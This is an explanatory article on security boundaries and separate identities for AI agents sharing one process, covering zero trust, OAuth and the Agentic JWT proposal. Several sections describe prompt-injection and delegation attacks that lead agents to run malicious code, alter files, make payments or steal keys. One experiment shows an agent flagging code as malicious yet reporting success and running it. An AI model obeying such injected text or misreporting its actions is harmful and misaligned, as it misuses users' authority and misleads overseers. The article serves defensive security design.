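# Trust Boundaries and Separate Identities for AI Agents That Share One Process

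## What a process, a client and an implicit trust zone are

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for its next action and carries it out, for instance by searching a database, sending an email or running code. In a multi-agent system, several agents work on one task. Usually one of them, the orchestrator, splits the task and assigns the parts to sub-agents, each with its own instructions and tools.

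Developers often run all the agents as one program on one machine. Outside services then receive every request from the same source, with the same credentials, whichever agent caused it. A company's records system cannot determine whether a request came from the sub-agent assigned to update records or from another that has just read an untrusted web page. Security engineers disagree about whether each agent should have its own identity and about where to put the trust boundary, the line at which a request or a piece of data needs a check before anyone acts on it.

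Most of the vocabulary is older than AI agents. "Process" comes from operating systems, and "client" comes from OAuth, the usual standard for giving one application access to another. "Implicit trust zone" comes from zero trust, an approach to security in which no user, device or program gets access just because of its location on a network. The standard account of zero trust is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as Special Publication (SP) 800-207.

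### What an operating system isolates

A process is a running program together with the memory that the operating system has given it. Each process uses memory addresses as if it had the machine to itself. The processor translates those addresses into physical locations using a table, and the kernel (the core of the operating system) keeps a separate table for each process, so the same address in two processes normally leads to two different places. If a program uses an address with no entry in its table, the processor interrupts the program and the kernel usually ends it. This is why a bug in a photo viewer cannot ordinarily expose a password held in a browser's memory.

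The kernel also controls a process's access to everything outside it. To open a file or a network connection, a program has to send a request to the kernel, which checks it against the process's user account. This boundary has gaps, some of them deliberate. Two processes can share memory if both are written to do so, and on many systems a debugger can read the memory of another process under the same account unless an administrator has forbidden it. Still, the kernel enforces the boundary whether or not the programs cooperate.

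Nothing comparable exists inside an ordinary process. A process can run many threads, which are sequences of instructions that execute side by side. The threads share memory, open files and connections, and normally a user account. The kernel checks whether that account may open a file, but not which function in the program asked for it.

Programming languages let developers mark data as private, but Python, which many agent frameworks use, treats this as a convention and doesn't enforce it. Any function can read the program's environment variables, where developers commonly keep passwords and keys for outside services. It can also import any module the program has loaded, or search the live objects that Python's memory manager tracks. Some technologies, such as WebAssembly, can partition a single process, but developers have to build their software for them.

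### Several agents in one program

LangGraph and CrewAI are two widely used open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems. In LangGraph the developer describes a graph. Each node is typically a function that takes the current state, a shared record of messages and results, and returns changes to it, and the edges determine which node runs next. A sub-agent can be a single node or a smaller graph that serves as one. In CrewAI the developer creates agent objects, each with a role, a goal and a list of tools, then writes tasks for them and gathers the lot into a "crew". The crew works through the tasks in order, or a manager agent hands them out. (CrewAI's own term for the choice between those two arrangements is "process", which has nothing to do with the operating system's.)

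In both frameworks, one agent by default hands work to another through a call between pieces of code in the same program. The language model usually runs on a provider's servers, while the program runs the loop around it. The framework sends the model an agent's instructions, the conversation so far and a description of the available tools. The model returns text, which may name a tool and its arguments. If it names a tool, the framework runs the function of that name. Two agents may therefore be two series of calls from the same program to the same model, differing only in the instructions and tool descriptions sent with each call.

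The tool list limits what an agent can do. An agent whose only tool searches the web cannot read the program's memory just by producing text that asks for it. But the framework's code enforces that limit, and it runs in the same memory as everything it is supposed to restrict. The limit fails if a tool function has a serious flaw, or if any agent has a tool that runs arbitrary code inside the process.

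Neither framework requires this arrangement, and both can call agents that run on other machines. The single process is the convenient default.

### Clients and tokens in OAuth

OAuth 2.0 lets an application use someone's data at another service without holding that person's password. The application is the client. The service that holds the data is the resource server, and an authorization server issues the tokens that grant access. When the client acts for a user, the usual sequence runs as follows:

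1. The developer registers the application with the authorization server, which assigns it a client identifier.
2. The application sends the user's browser to the authorization server, along with the identifier and a list of the permissions it wants ("scopes"), such as reading a calendar.
3. The user logs in there and consents. The authorization server sends the browser back to the application with a one-time code.
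4. The application exchanges the code for an access token over a direct connection, and proves in doing so that it is the party that started the sequence.
5. The application attaches the token to each request. The resource server checks that the token is genuine, has not expired, is meant for this server and covers the requested action.

When no user takes part, the application can obtain a token with its own credentials and skip the browser steps.

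A typical token identifies the user, the client and the scopes. In its basic form it has no field for the part of the application that sent the request. Nor does OAuth fix how a client maps onto running programs: one client may run as a thousand copies on a thousand servers, and one process could hold the credentials of several clients. That outside services receive requests from one client when five agents are at work is thus a habit of deployment, and nothing in the standard demands it. ("Client process", from here on, means the process in which an OAuth client runs.)

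Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo point out in NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on identity for AI agents, that such tokens do not prove who is using them and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. In August 2025, attackers stole the OAuth tokens of Drift, an AI sales chat agent that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer records, according to Kovalsky's *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*. They used the tokens to take data from more than 700 organizations.

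One remedy is proof of possession, which requires whoever presents a token to prove that they also control a private key tied to it. NIST recommends a protocol for this called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). The client generates a private key and a matching public key, and the authorization server ties the token to the public key. With every request, the client sends a short statement, signed with the private key, that names the web address and the type of request. The resource server checks the signature and confirms that the key matches the token. A thief who copies the token from a log file cannot use it without the private key.

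DPoP protects against token theft from outside the process. If the private key is in the process's memory, any code in that process may be able to sign with it. Keeping the key in separate hardware prevents copying, but code that can request signatures from the hardware can still use the key.

### Clients in the Model Context Protocol

"Client" has another meaning in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. In MCP, the whole application, such as a chat program or a code editor, is the host. Each source of tools is a server, and the host creates a separate client for each server it connects to. An MCP client is thus a component inside an application, whereas an OAuth client is the application itself.

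*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) notes that MCP uses OAuth as its primary method for authorizing access by agents. When the server is remote, the MCP client acts as the OAuth client and obtains a token for that server. A host connected to a calendar, a code repository and a payroll system may hold three tokens in three MCP clients. This separates the servers from one another but not the agents, since the orchestrator and every sub-agent in the host may send requests through the same three connections.

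### Confused deputies and prompt injection

Even when the right program holds a valid token, it can use that token for the wrong person. Norm Hardy named this problem the confused deputy in 1988. A confused deputy is a component with legitimate authority that is induced to use it by someone without that authority. Hardy's example was a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a commercial time-sharing computer. The compiler had permission to write usage statistics into a protected directory, and it also let users name a file for debugging output. A user entered the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and nothing in the request indicated whose authority the compiler was using.

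An attacker can do this to an AI agent through prompt injection, which means placing text in the agent's input that the model follows as if it were an instruction. In the case Kovalsky describes, the text is in a document or an email that the agent reads. The attacker doesn't need to steal a credential, because the agent uses its own.

Rose and colleagues anticipated something close to this in 2020, in a short passage on software that helps administer a network. They warned that an attacker who can interact with such software might trick it into performing a task the attacker lacks the privilege to perform. They added that the software may need weaker authentication than a person would, such as an API key instead of several factors.

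### Subjects, resources and the last check

In the zero trust model, a subject asks for access to a resource. Subjects are users, applications and other non-human entities that request information. Resources include all data sources and computing services, including printers. Two components stand between the subject and the resource. The policy decision point decides whether to allow the request, and the policy enforcement point lets it through or blocks it. Rose and colleagues divide the decision point into an engine that makes the decision and an administrator that carries it out by opening or closing the connection and, where necessary, issuing a token. In an OAuth system, the authorization server does much of the deciding and the resource server does much of the enforcing.

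The implicit trust zone is the area behind the enforcement point, where everything has at least the level of trust that the last check established. The paper compares it to an airport. Every passenger goes through the security checkpoint to reach the gates, where the airport treats all passengers, crew and staff as trusted. The checkpoint can't control what happens beyond it, so the paper concludes that the zone should be as small as possible, with the checks as close as possible to the resource.

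Applying the term "implicit trust zone" to a client process stretches it a little. In NIST's diagram, the subject is in front of the check and the trust zone is behind it, on the resource's side, whereas a program full of agents is normally the party making the request. The definition still fits, because once the program has authenticated and holds a token, every agent in it has the trust granted to the program, and no further check separates them. It fits more closely when the program itself receives requests. A user logs in, the request passes a check on entry, and the orchestrator and sub-agents then pass work among themselves without another check.

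Three of the publication's seven tenets bear on this. First, the system grants access per session, after evaluating trust in the requester. It grants only the privileges the task needs, and permission for one resource does not carry over to another. Second, policy is dynamic, so a decision can depend on the state of the client, the software and the device, and on past behavior. Third, the system enforces all of this before it allows access and repeats the checks during the session. The publication describes the tenets as an ideal that an organization may not fully reach, and it is imprecise about how often a check must happen. Its definition of zero trust refers to "per-request" decisions, while the tenet on sessions accepts an evaluation from "sometime recently".

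Both least privilege and behavior-based policy depend on what the system treats as the subject. If the subject is the whole program, its least privilege includes everything that any of its agents needs, and its history mixes the behavior of all of them. Rose and colleagues give the example of a human resources employee who normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records a day and whose account raises an alert if the number suddenly passes 100. A policy engine that has one history for five agents has a much less precise baseline for detecting such changes.

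The publication also describes a deployment that draws boundaries within a single device. Each approved application runs in its own compartment, such as a virtual machine or a container, which protects it from the other applications and the rest of the machine. The enforcement point accepts requests from those applications and refuses requests from anything else on the device. The organization has to maintain the compartments and make sure that each application in them is secure. This deployment is the closest in the publication to the problem of agents in one program, but it isolates whole applications, so it does not separate agents that run inside the same application.

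### Workload identity in SP 800-207A

Three years later, NIST's *A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications* (SP 800-207A; Chandramouli and Butcher, 2023) extended the model to applications made of microservices, small programs that run across several data centers and clouds and call one another over a network. Network addresses don't reliably identify the caller, because services move between machines and sit behind intermediaries that hide their addresses. Each service should therefore have a workload identity, an identity for a running piece of software rather than a person, and prove it to other services with a short-lived cryptographic credential. The publication's example is the SPIFFE ID, a standardized workload name that comes with a verifiable document.

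According to the paper, services would ideally authenticate on every request, but that would slow applications down too much. The paper instead recommends authenticating once per connection and keeping connections short, perhaps 15 to 30 minutes. The user's identity travels separately, in a token that each service along the way checks.

A sidecar proxy does most of the enforcement. It is a separate program that runs beside each instance of an application and intercepts all traffic in and out. Its rules can be quite narrow. In one example from Chandramouli and Butcher, one service may contact another only on one port, only to read, and only under one path. They require that such enforcement be impossible to bypass, verifiable and independent of the application's code.

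Agents that share one process fall outside this scheme. When an orchestrator calls a sub-agent as a function, no traffic leaves the process, so the proxy has nothing to intercept. Any check that the agent framework performs itself is part of the application's code and therefore not independent of it. SP 800-207A assigns identities to applications and services, but not to the parts inside them.

### Whether an agent inside a process is a subject

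SP 800-207 does not say whether an agent inside a process is a subject in its own right, and its text supports either answer. A sub-agent that asks for a customer's record looks like a non-human entity requesting information from a resource, which fits the introduction's description of subjects. Elsewhere, SP 800-207 describes an authorized subject as a combination of user, application or service, and device, and all three can be identical for two agents in one process. It also says that the database of subjects covers "human and processes". That might make the process the subject, but it is unclear whether "processes" is meant in the operating-system sense. Its example of a non-human subject is a service account, which any number of agents can use.

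The omission is not surprising in a document from August 2020. The document usually uses "agent" to mean software on a laptop that forwards requests to the enforcement point. It discusses artificial intelligence mainly as a tool for running the network's defenses, and it calls the question of how such tools should authenticate "an open issue".

NIST returned to the subject in February 2026, when Booth and colleagues asked the public whether agent identities should be tied to particular hardware, software or organizational boundaries, how to enforce those ties, and how zero trust applies to agents. By August NIST had partly answered that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the user or system that operates them. Fisher and Galluzzo added that the infrastructure an agent runs on greatly affects how it can be identified, but they did not discuss several agents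 sharing one process. In October, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) set out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent under these principles is an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for, though NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten.

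Commentators have mostly read zero trust the same way. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* lists a separate identity for every agent as its first control, because a log of shared credentials cannot show who started an action. Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* (2026) goes further and describes agents as identities, not "software components embedded inside applications". In a LangGraph or CrewAI program, however, the agents are software components embedded inside an application. Requiring each agent to have an identity does not settle what counts as one agent, or what could verify its identity in memory that it shares with the others.

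Those who would put the trust boundary at each agent treat the agent as the subject, while those who would put it at the workload treat the process or container as the subject and leave finer distinctions to the application. If every agent has its own isolated runtime, the subject is the same under both views, but this requires more infrastructure. Checking each action focuses less on who the subject is than on whether that step should go ahead, given the data behind it.

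## How agents in one process come to share authority

Wherever they would put the trust boundary, security engineers are responding to the same problem: agents that share a program can act with permissions that their own jobs do not require. Goswami (2025), in *Secure Intent Protocol*, gives a compact example. The document is an Internet-Draft, which means work in progress and not a standard, and it proposes an extension to OAuth called Agentic JWT. (JWT, short for JSON Web Token, is a common format for access tokens.)

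In one example, a program that repairs software vulnerabilities has a supervisor agent that coordinates three sub-agents: a planner, a classifier and a patcher. The classifier has few privileges and the patcher has many, and the classifier induces the patcher to modify critical system files. Even a classifier that isn't malicious could do this if it sorts vulnerability reports that outsiders can write and one of them contains a prompt injection. The service that hosts the code receives a valid token with permission to write. According to Goswami, OAuth cannot detect the trick, because nothing in a bearer token ties the agent's action to what the user intended.

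### Counting the permissions

In a sample token request from the draft, the patcher asks for permission to write to the code repository and read vulnerability data. The other permission assignments here are illustrative. Suppose the program uses three permissions: repo:read, repo:write and vulnerability:read. The supervisor only hands out work, so it needs none of them.

| Agent | Permissions its job requires | Number required | Number a shared credential grants | Excess |
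|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | none | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Planner | repo:read | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Classifier | vulnerability:read | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Patcher | repo:read, repo:write, vulnerability:read | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | | 5 | 12 | 7 |

The program needs five agent-permission pairs. A credential that all four agents share has to cover every permission any of them needs, so it grants 4 × 3 = 12 pairs, seven more than necessary. Three of those seven each give write access to an agent that never needs to write.

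The excess grows quickly as a program expands. Suppose the developer adds a fifth agent that notifies the engineering team and needs one new permission, to send email. The program now needs six agent-permission pairs, but the shared credential grants 5 × 4 = 20, so the excess doubles from 7 to 14.

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, made a similar comparison at a larger scale, using 2,000 random cases of delegation in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions. When the main agent passed its credential unchanged to a sub-agent, an attacker who controlled the sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions every time. When a separate program issued each sub-agent a token narrowed to its task, the attacker could reach 1.5 actions on average. This result follows almost directly from the setup, since a credential that covers every action lets whoever holds it take every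 action. Both researchers also work for VotalAI, a company that sells access controls for agents. They emphasize the trend more than the ratio, because an attacker's reach grows with the system under a shared credential but depends only on the task under a narrowed one.

The patcher's excess in the table is zero, so even a perfect allocation of permissions would leave it able to change critical files, which is what the injected text is meant to make it do. Whether a separate identity for each agent would help therefore depends on how the classifier comes to use the patcher's authority. It could do so through a shared credential, through the program's memory and code, or through text that the patcher's model reads.

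### Shared credentials

Goswami's companion paper *Agentic JWT* (2025) points out that when every tool function attaches the same token to its requests, the developer has to settle for one broad set of client-level permissions.

Suppose the developer gave the classifier a general-purpose tool for calling the code-hosting service so that it could look up reports. An injected instruction leads the model to request a write instead of a read. The tool function attaches the program's token, which has the repo:write permission, so the service changes the file without any involvement from the patcher.

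The attack depends on which tools the classifier has. If its only tool retrieves a report by number, the model cannot request a write, and the excess permissions go unused. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines how much protection such limits give, by auditing the public code of three agent toolkits, including LangChain and LangGraph. All three limit which tools an agent can see, but by default none of them checks whether a particular call is permissible given its arguments. LangGraph typically checks only that the arguments have the right form, so an attacker's bank account number would pass the same check as a merchant's.

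Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated this with a mock payment system, in which LangChain's default code carried out a fixed instruction to redirect payouts to an attacker's account. The instruction stood in for the output of a compromised model, so the test covered only the framework. A companion test of 27 models measured how likely models are to make such a request. When the injections were written to look like part of the user's task, 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorized action about 60% of the time on average, and 15 flagship models about 19%. The gap could matter in multi-agent programs, where a developer may well choose a cheap model for a routine job such as classifying reports.

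Dantuluri and Sundi reached a similar conclusion by running LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model. LangGraph allowed tool calls outside the agent's task. Dantuluri and Sundi also inspected the code of CrewAI and of AutoGen, Microsoft's multi-agent framework, and found no built-in restriction on such calls. They note that none of these frameworks claims to be an authorization system.

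Separate identities help most clearly here. If the classifier had its own token, limited to `vulnerability:read`, the code-hosting service would reject the write regardless of the model's output.

### Shared memory and code

Code that runs inside the process can use the patcher's authority without going through the patcher's model. It can read the patcher's token from memory, call the patcher's tool function directly, or change the patcher's instructions and tool list. Goswami lists several of these threats, including stealing tokens from a copy of the program's memory and altering an agent's prompt or tools while the program runs.

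An attacker can gain this access through a flawed tool function, a tool that runs code inside the process, or a compromised software library. These conditions are hard to meet, but an agent that analyzes data or tests software often has a tool for running code, and the developer decides whether that code runs inside the main process.

A separate identity offers much less protection in this case, since the patcher's token and its private key may be in the same memory as everything else. Dantuluri and Sundi's system tied each token to the workload identity of the agent that received it. In one of their tests, the system rejected stolen tokens unless the attacker could also present the victim's identity, in which case the tokens worked. The researchers state this limit as an assumption of their design. Two agents in one process may have the same workload identity, and then tying a token to the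 workload does not separate them.

### Text passed from one agent to another

The classifier can also get the patcher to act through the text it returns to the supervisor. Suppose it reads a report containing injected text and returns a summary that calls for an urgent change to a certain system file. The supervisor includes the summary in the patcher's instructions. The patcher's model treats it as part of the task and calls its own tool, using its own token and a permission it is supposed to have. This requires no transfer of credentials or unauthorized reads.

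*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar case. A user authorizes an orchestrator to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent, but not the restriction that the task was read-only. The finance agent's tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment. The service at the end of the chain can confirm who called it but cannot determine that text in an email prompted the call.

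*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search agent that has no tool for unlocking a door and asks another agent that has one. Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as taking any action outside the minimal set that would fulfill the user's request. They count messages between agents as actions, so the definition covers requests like the search agent's. By this definition, the patcher can escalate its privileges while staying within its permissions, because its actions are measured against the user's task. The definition's weakness, which Ji and colleagues acknowledge, is that the minimal set is usually not known in advance.

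Separate identities do not stop this kind of attack by themselves, because the agent is using a permission it is meant to have. They can help if agents pass along the limits of the original request with the work. If the orchestrator in the invoice case had passed on a read-only token, and the finance agent had been unable to substitute its own, the payment would have failed. The patching program is harder to protect this way because the patcher always needs to write. Its token would have to specify which files it may change, and someone would have to know that before the patcher starts.

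### What the outside service's log records

The sample access token in *Agentic JWT* contains the issuer, the application's name, the intended service, the issue and expiry times, a serial number and the permissions, but nothing that identifies the agent. Suppose the code-hosting service logs the token's information with each request and its outcome, and the attacker wants the same change to the same critical file each time.

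| How the classifier gets the file changed | Log entry when all agents share one credential | Log entry when each agent has its own |
|---|---|---|
| It sends the write request through its own tool | Patching program changed the file | Classifier asked to change the file; refused |
| Code run by its tool takes the patcher's credential | Patching program changed the file | Patcher changed the file |
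| Its text persuades the patcher's model | Patching program changed the file | Patcher changed the file |

When the agents share a credential, an investigator sees the same log entry in all three cases, and would see it for a legitimate repair too. Separate identities expose and block the misuse of a shared credential, but they do not distinguish theft from persuasion. In both of those cases the entry names the patcher and omits the classifier, although the patcher acted only in the case of persuasion.

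Goswami would add a record of delegation to the token, but this fills only part of the gap. In the draft's sample request, the supervisor delegates to the planner, which delegates to the patcher. A classifier whose summary only influenced one of them would not appear in that chain. The program's own records could show the summary, but code inside the process writes them, so an attacker who can run code there may be able to change them.

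### Experiments on agents that use one another's privileges

The most informative experiments of 2025 and 2026 test agents that pass text to one another. Separate identities help least in this case, and the results are worse than one would expect from the usual tests of prompt injection on a single agent.

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) studied AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, mostly in their default configurations. The user asked for something harmless, such as the contents of a web page. The page contained text that an agent reported to the orchestrator as if it were an error message, and the orchestrator then had another agent run the attacker's code. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Gemini 1.5, all now old, and the researchers ran each variant ten times.

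Attacks through a web page succeeded 45% to 64% of the time, depending on the framework and the type of orchestrator. Individual combinations ranged from 2% to 100%. Established forms of prompt injection succeeded in at most 1% of attempts on the same systems. GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when a user directly asked it to, but the web page attack succeeded in 58% to 90% of runs with that model. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognized the code as malicious and warned about it in its output, but it reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the code.

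The agents in these tests probably shared a process. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) observes that frameworks such as AutoGen and CrewAI express and run the whole agent system as a single framework-specific program. But the attack depended on the orchestrator acting on a sub-agent's report, not on shared memory, so the same messages sent between two machines should have had the same effect.

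In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested how 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, responded to a malicious command from a user, a document or another agent. They used LangGraph and gave an agent access to a computer's command line. The command ran on 17 models when a user sent it directly, on 15 when the agent found it hidden in a document, and on all 18 when a second agent, without command-line access, found it in a document and passed it on. Llama 4 refused the command from the user and the document but ran it when it came from the other agent.

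These counts use a low threshold for vulnerability. Each model faced six versions of the attack, with up to three runs of each, and counted as "vulnerable" if any run succeeded. The results also don't clearly support the researchers' conclusion that models trust other agents more than people. The agent with command-line access may have complied because its only job was to carry out its partner's instructions, or because it received the command without the suspicious text that had surrounded it in the document.

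In a follow-up with three of the models, the attack failed when the second agent had only a tool for testing network connections, because the agent extracted the network address from the message and ignored the rest. The attack succeeded on all three models when the second agent had a file-search tool with an option for running other programs. What the first agent could obtain depended on what the second agent's tools allowed, even when the tools had a narrow stated purpose. All the agents ran on one machine under an ordinary user account, most likely in one process given LangGraph's defaults.

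*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these experiments, identifies a specific cause. Developers train models to give more weight to instructions from the user than to text that a tool returns. But when a coding assistant delegates work to a sub-agent, it presents its instructions as a message from the user, so text from an untrusted file can reach the sub-agent with the user's authority. In one comparison, GPT-5.5 read a file containing a request to start a program with an obvious back door, and refused. When the main agent passed the same request to a sub-agent running the same model, the sub-agent started the program.

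He and colleagues tried 13 harmful objectives, such as stealing a key or deleting a database, on six coding assistants, including Claude Code with Opus 4.8, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Kimi with Kimi 3. Three existing injection methods, with up to ten attempts each, achieved at most one objective on five of the assistants and up to seven on Gemini CLI. Delegation achieved all 13 objectives on all six assistants. Its success rate per attempt ranged from about 32% on Claude Code (13 successes in roughly 41 attempts) to 100% on Codex.

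Three of the assistants can have a second model review each action before it runs, but the attack still achieved all 13 objectives with that review on. In one case the reviewing model classified the action as high risk but approved it because it believed the user had explicitly agreed, when the main agent had in fact written the message. The problem is how much weight a model gives to an instruction, not access to credentials, since a sub-agent in such a tool may have the same permissions as the main agent. Giving the sub-agent a separate identity would not have corrected the mislabeled message, and neither would running it in a separate process if the assistant still labeled the message as the user's. Defenses that track where data came from address this problem more directly.

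### Disclosures about commercial products

In November 2025 the security company AppOmni disclosed a comparable weakness in Now Assist, the AI platform of the business software company ServiceNow. By default, the platform grouped agents into teams whose members could find and recruit one another. An attacker could plant text where one agent would read it, and that agent could recruit another to copy company data, change records or gain further privileges. The attack worked even with the product's protection features on.

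Aaron Costello, who leads AppOmni's research on hosted software, told The Hacker News (2025) that the behavior was the expected result of certain default settings, not a bug. AppOmni mainly recommended separating agents by duty and having people supervise them. It is unclear whether ServiceNow runs the agents in one process, but the attack depended on which agents could recruit which others, and a customer can change that without moving anything to another process.

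A compromised coding assistant can rewrite another assistant's configuration to give it additional capabilities, even when the two run in separate processes. Johann Rehberger described this attack in September 2025 in Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, and Willison (2025) summarized it using the example of GitHub Copilot and Claude Code on the same computer. Developers of such tools had begun to prevent each assistant from changing its own settings, but this did not stop a different assistant from changing them. Kaplan (2026), in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, tested the technique the following March and found that it still worked despite improvements in how the assistants protect themselves.

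The operating system keeps the memory of two such assistants separate. But both normally run under the user's account, so the kernel lets either edit the other's configuration files. Separate processes would therefore not be enough to protect the patcher from the classifier if both could still write to the same files.

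## The case for giving each agent its own identity inside the process

Agents can share one process and still have separate identities. In Goswami's proposal, Agentic JWT, each agent in the program has its own name, cryptographic key and fingerprint of its configuration. The authorization server issues tokens to individual agents instead of to the whole program.

OAuth could treat a program as a single client because an ordinary application has code that its developers can audit, that doesn't change while it runs, and that keeps instructions separate from data. A user who approves the application therefore approves a known set of actions. In a multi-agent program, a model chooses the actions while the program runs, and text that an agent reads can change them, so approving the program no longer determines what it will do. Goswami concludes that the agent is a more natural unit of identity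 than the application, and that each agent should count as a possible threat to the others in its process.

A single agent has a narrower job than the whole program, though it is no more predictable. Nobody can list in advance everything the patching program might do, but its developer can be sure that the classifier never needs to write to the code repository. Giving the classifier its own identity lets the authorization server apply that limit to it.

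Goswami compares OAuth scopes to permission to enter a building. The permission doesn't specify a person's task inside, such as attending a meeting in one conference room. Developers can't define a scope for every combination of calls a model might make, so Agentic JWT keeps the scopes and adds a record of the task to the token.

Existing OAuth extensions cover parts of this. Token Exchange can record that one party is acting for another, and DPoP ties a token to a key, but Goswami objects that neither ties an agent's action to the user's original request. A developer could still get a good deal of separation from ordinary OAuth by registering the four agents as four clients, each with its own scopes and DPoP key, because one process may act as several clients. Agentic JWT adds the fingerprint, which ties an identity to a particular configuration, and the record of the task.

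The proposal also lets developers keep their program in one process. They add a library, which Goswami calls a shim, that works out which agent is making a call, obtains a token for that agent and signs the request. Services that do not support Agentic JWT can ignore the extra fields and treat the token as an ordinary one.

### Registering agents and workflows

The application first registers with the authorization server, which records its identifier and the scopes it may use. It then registers each agent by sending the agent's full configuration and a public key. In the sample configuration in Goswami's Internet-Draft, the patcher has:

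- the identifier `vulnerability-patcher-v1`
- a prompt that makes it responsible for patching vulnerable software packages
- tools for reading the list of packages, looking up vulnerabilities and creating a patch
- settings that name the model, set its randomness to zero and limit the length of its output

The server calculates a checksum from this configuration and stores it with the public key and a version number. The reference implementation accepts registrations only with an administrator-level token, which should keep an agent from registering a new identity during a task.

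Any change to the prompt, tools or settings requires a new registration, and from then on the server accepts only the newest checksum. If old and new copies of a program both run during an update, the old copies will stop getting tokens.

Developers can also register a workflow, an ordered list of steps with the agent allowed to carry out each one. The draft's example has five steps: analyze the package list, plan the patch, get approval, apply the patch and verify it. Only the patcher may apply the patch, and only after the approval step.

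### Calculating the checksum

The checksum is a hash, a short value of fixed length calculated from a longer input. The slightest change to the input produces an unrelated value, and finding two inputs with the same value is infeasible in practice. Agentic JWT uses the SHA-256 hash function:

checksum = SHA-256(canonical JSON(identifier, prompt, tools, model settings))

The calculation in Goswami's draft works as follows:

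1. The shim collects the agent's identifier, prompt template, tools and model settings.
2. It removes differences that don't matter. It strips blank lines and extra spaces from the prompt, sorts the tools by name and drops parameters that a framework such as LangChain or CrewAI adds to a tool for its own use.
3. It writes the result as canonical JSON, a version of the JSON data format with fixed rules for order and spacing, so that the same configuration always produces the same text.
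4. It applies SHA-256 to that text and writes the result as 64 hexadecimal characters.

Adding a blank line to the patcher's prompt leaves the checksum unchanged, but adding a word or raising the randomness setting from 0 to 0.1 changes it completely. By default, the checksum covers a tool's name, description and parameters but not its code. Developers can include the code of sensitive tools, but must then register the agent again whenever that code changes.

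The draft's sample code does not follow the draft's own rules. They require canonical JSON without spaces between elements, but the sample uses a standard Python function that puts a space after every comma and colon. The sample also gives some fields different names. A developer who follows the rules and another who copies the code would calculate different checksums for the same agent, and the server would reject one of them. This doesn't matter while everyone uses the same library, but a published protocol should let people write compatible software independently.

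The server must also reject any checksum it has already stored, which Goswami presents as a defense against impersonation. But the checksum's input includes the identifier, so a copy of the patcher under another name has a different checksum, and the server accepts it. The rule catches only a second registration under the same name.

### How the patcher gets its token

Suppose the supervisor and planner have finished, a person has approved the plan, and the patcher's model calls the tool that creates the patch. The tool has to write to the repository, so the shim requests a token for the patcher.

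According to Goswami's paper, the shim first identifies the calling agent by searching the chain of running functions for one that it linked to the patcher at startup. Goswami calls this link a bridge identifier and relies on it to stop agents from impersonating one another inside the process. In most passages of the paper, the shim then recalculates the checksum for each request, but in one it appears to retrieve the value from startup. Only recalculating the checksum would reveal a change to the prompt while the program was running.

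The shim then sends the authorization server:

- the patcher's identifier and checksum
- the workflow and the current step
- the scopes it wants, `repo:write` and `vulnerability:read`
- the service the token is for
- the chain of agents that delegated the task, and the steps completed so far

It also presents an ordinary token for the application, so an outsider who has learned the patcher's checksum can't get a token with that alone.

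Goswami's draft requires the server to proceed in this order:

1. Confirm that the request uses the Agentic JWT method.
2. Find the patcher's identifier in the registry.
3. Compare the checksum in the request with the latest registered one.
4. If workflow checks are on, confirm that the patcher may perform this step, that the required earlier steps are complete and that any necessary approval has taken place.
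5. Create and sign the token.

The patcher's request passes, but in the third step the server only compares two strings. It cannot observe the running agent, so the result depends on the shim reporting the right checksum, and other code in the same memory may be able to change that checksum.

The fourth step also has weaknesses. Unless the server requires workflow checks, they run only when a field in the request turns them on, so a program can avoid the approval requirement by leaving the field out. The program also supplies the list of completed steps, so a false entry could make it look as if someone had approved the patch. Elsewhere in the draft, Goswami expects the authorization server to track the workflow's progress itself. That would prevent the false entry, but the required sequence doesn't include it.

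A more basic omission is that none of the five steps compares the requested scopes with those the agent should have. The server may grant fewer scopes than the shim requested, but neither the agent's record nor the workflow has a field for the agent's permitted scopes. The clearest benefit of separate identities is that the classifier's token cannot authorize a write. To get that benefit, the authorization server's operator must add a list of permitted scopes for each agent.

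### What the token contains

The authorization server returns what Goswami calls an intent token. The patcher's token would contain the following:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | `vulnerability-patcher-v1` |
| Audience | The code-hosting service |
| Lifetime | 300 seconds |
| Scopes | `repo:write` and `vulnerability:read` |
| Key | The patcher's public key |
| Task | The workflow and the step "apply patch" |
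| Delegation hash | 16 characters calculated from the names of the supervisor, planner and patcher |
| Step hash | 16 characters calculated from the steps so far |
| Agent proof | The patcher's checksum and registration number |

The short lifetime limits how long a stolen token is useful. Goswami recommends 5 to 10 minutes because a token represents one step of a task and the state of a workflow can change quickly.

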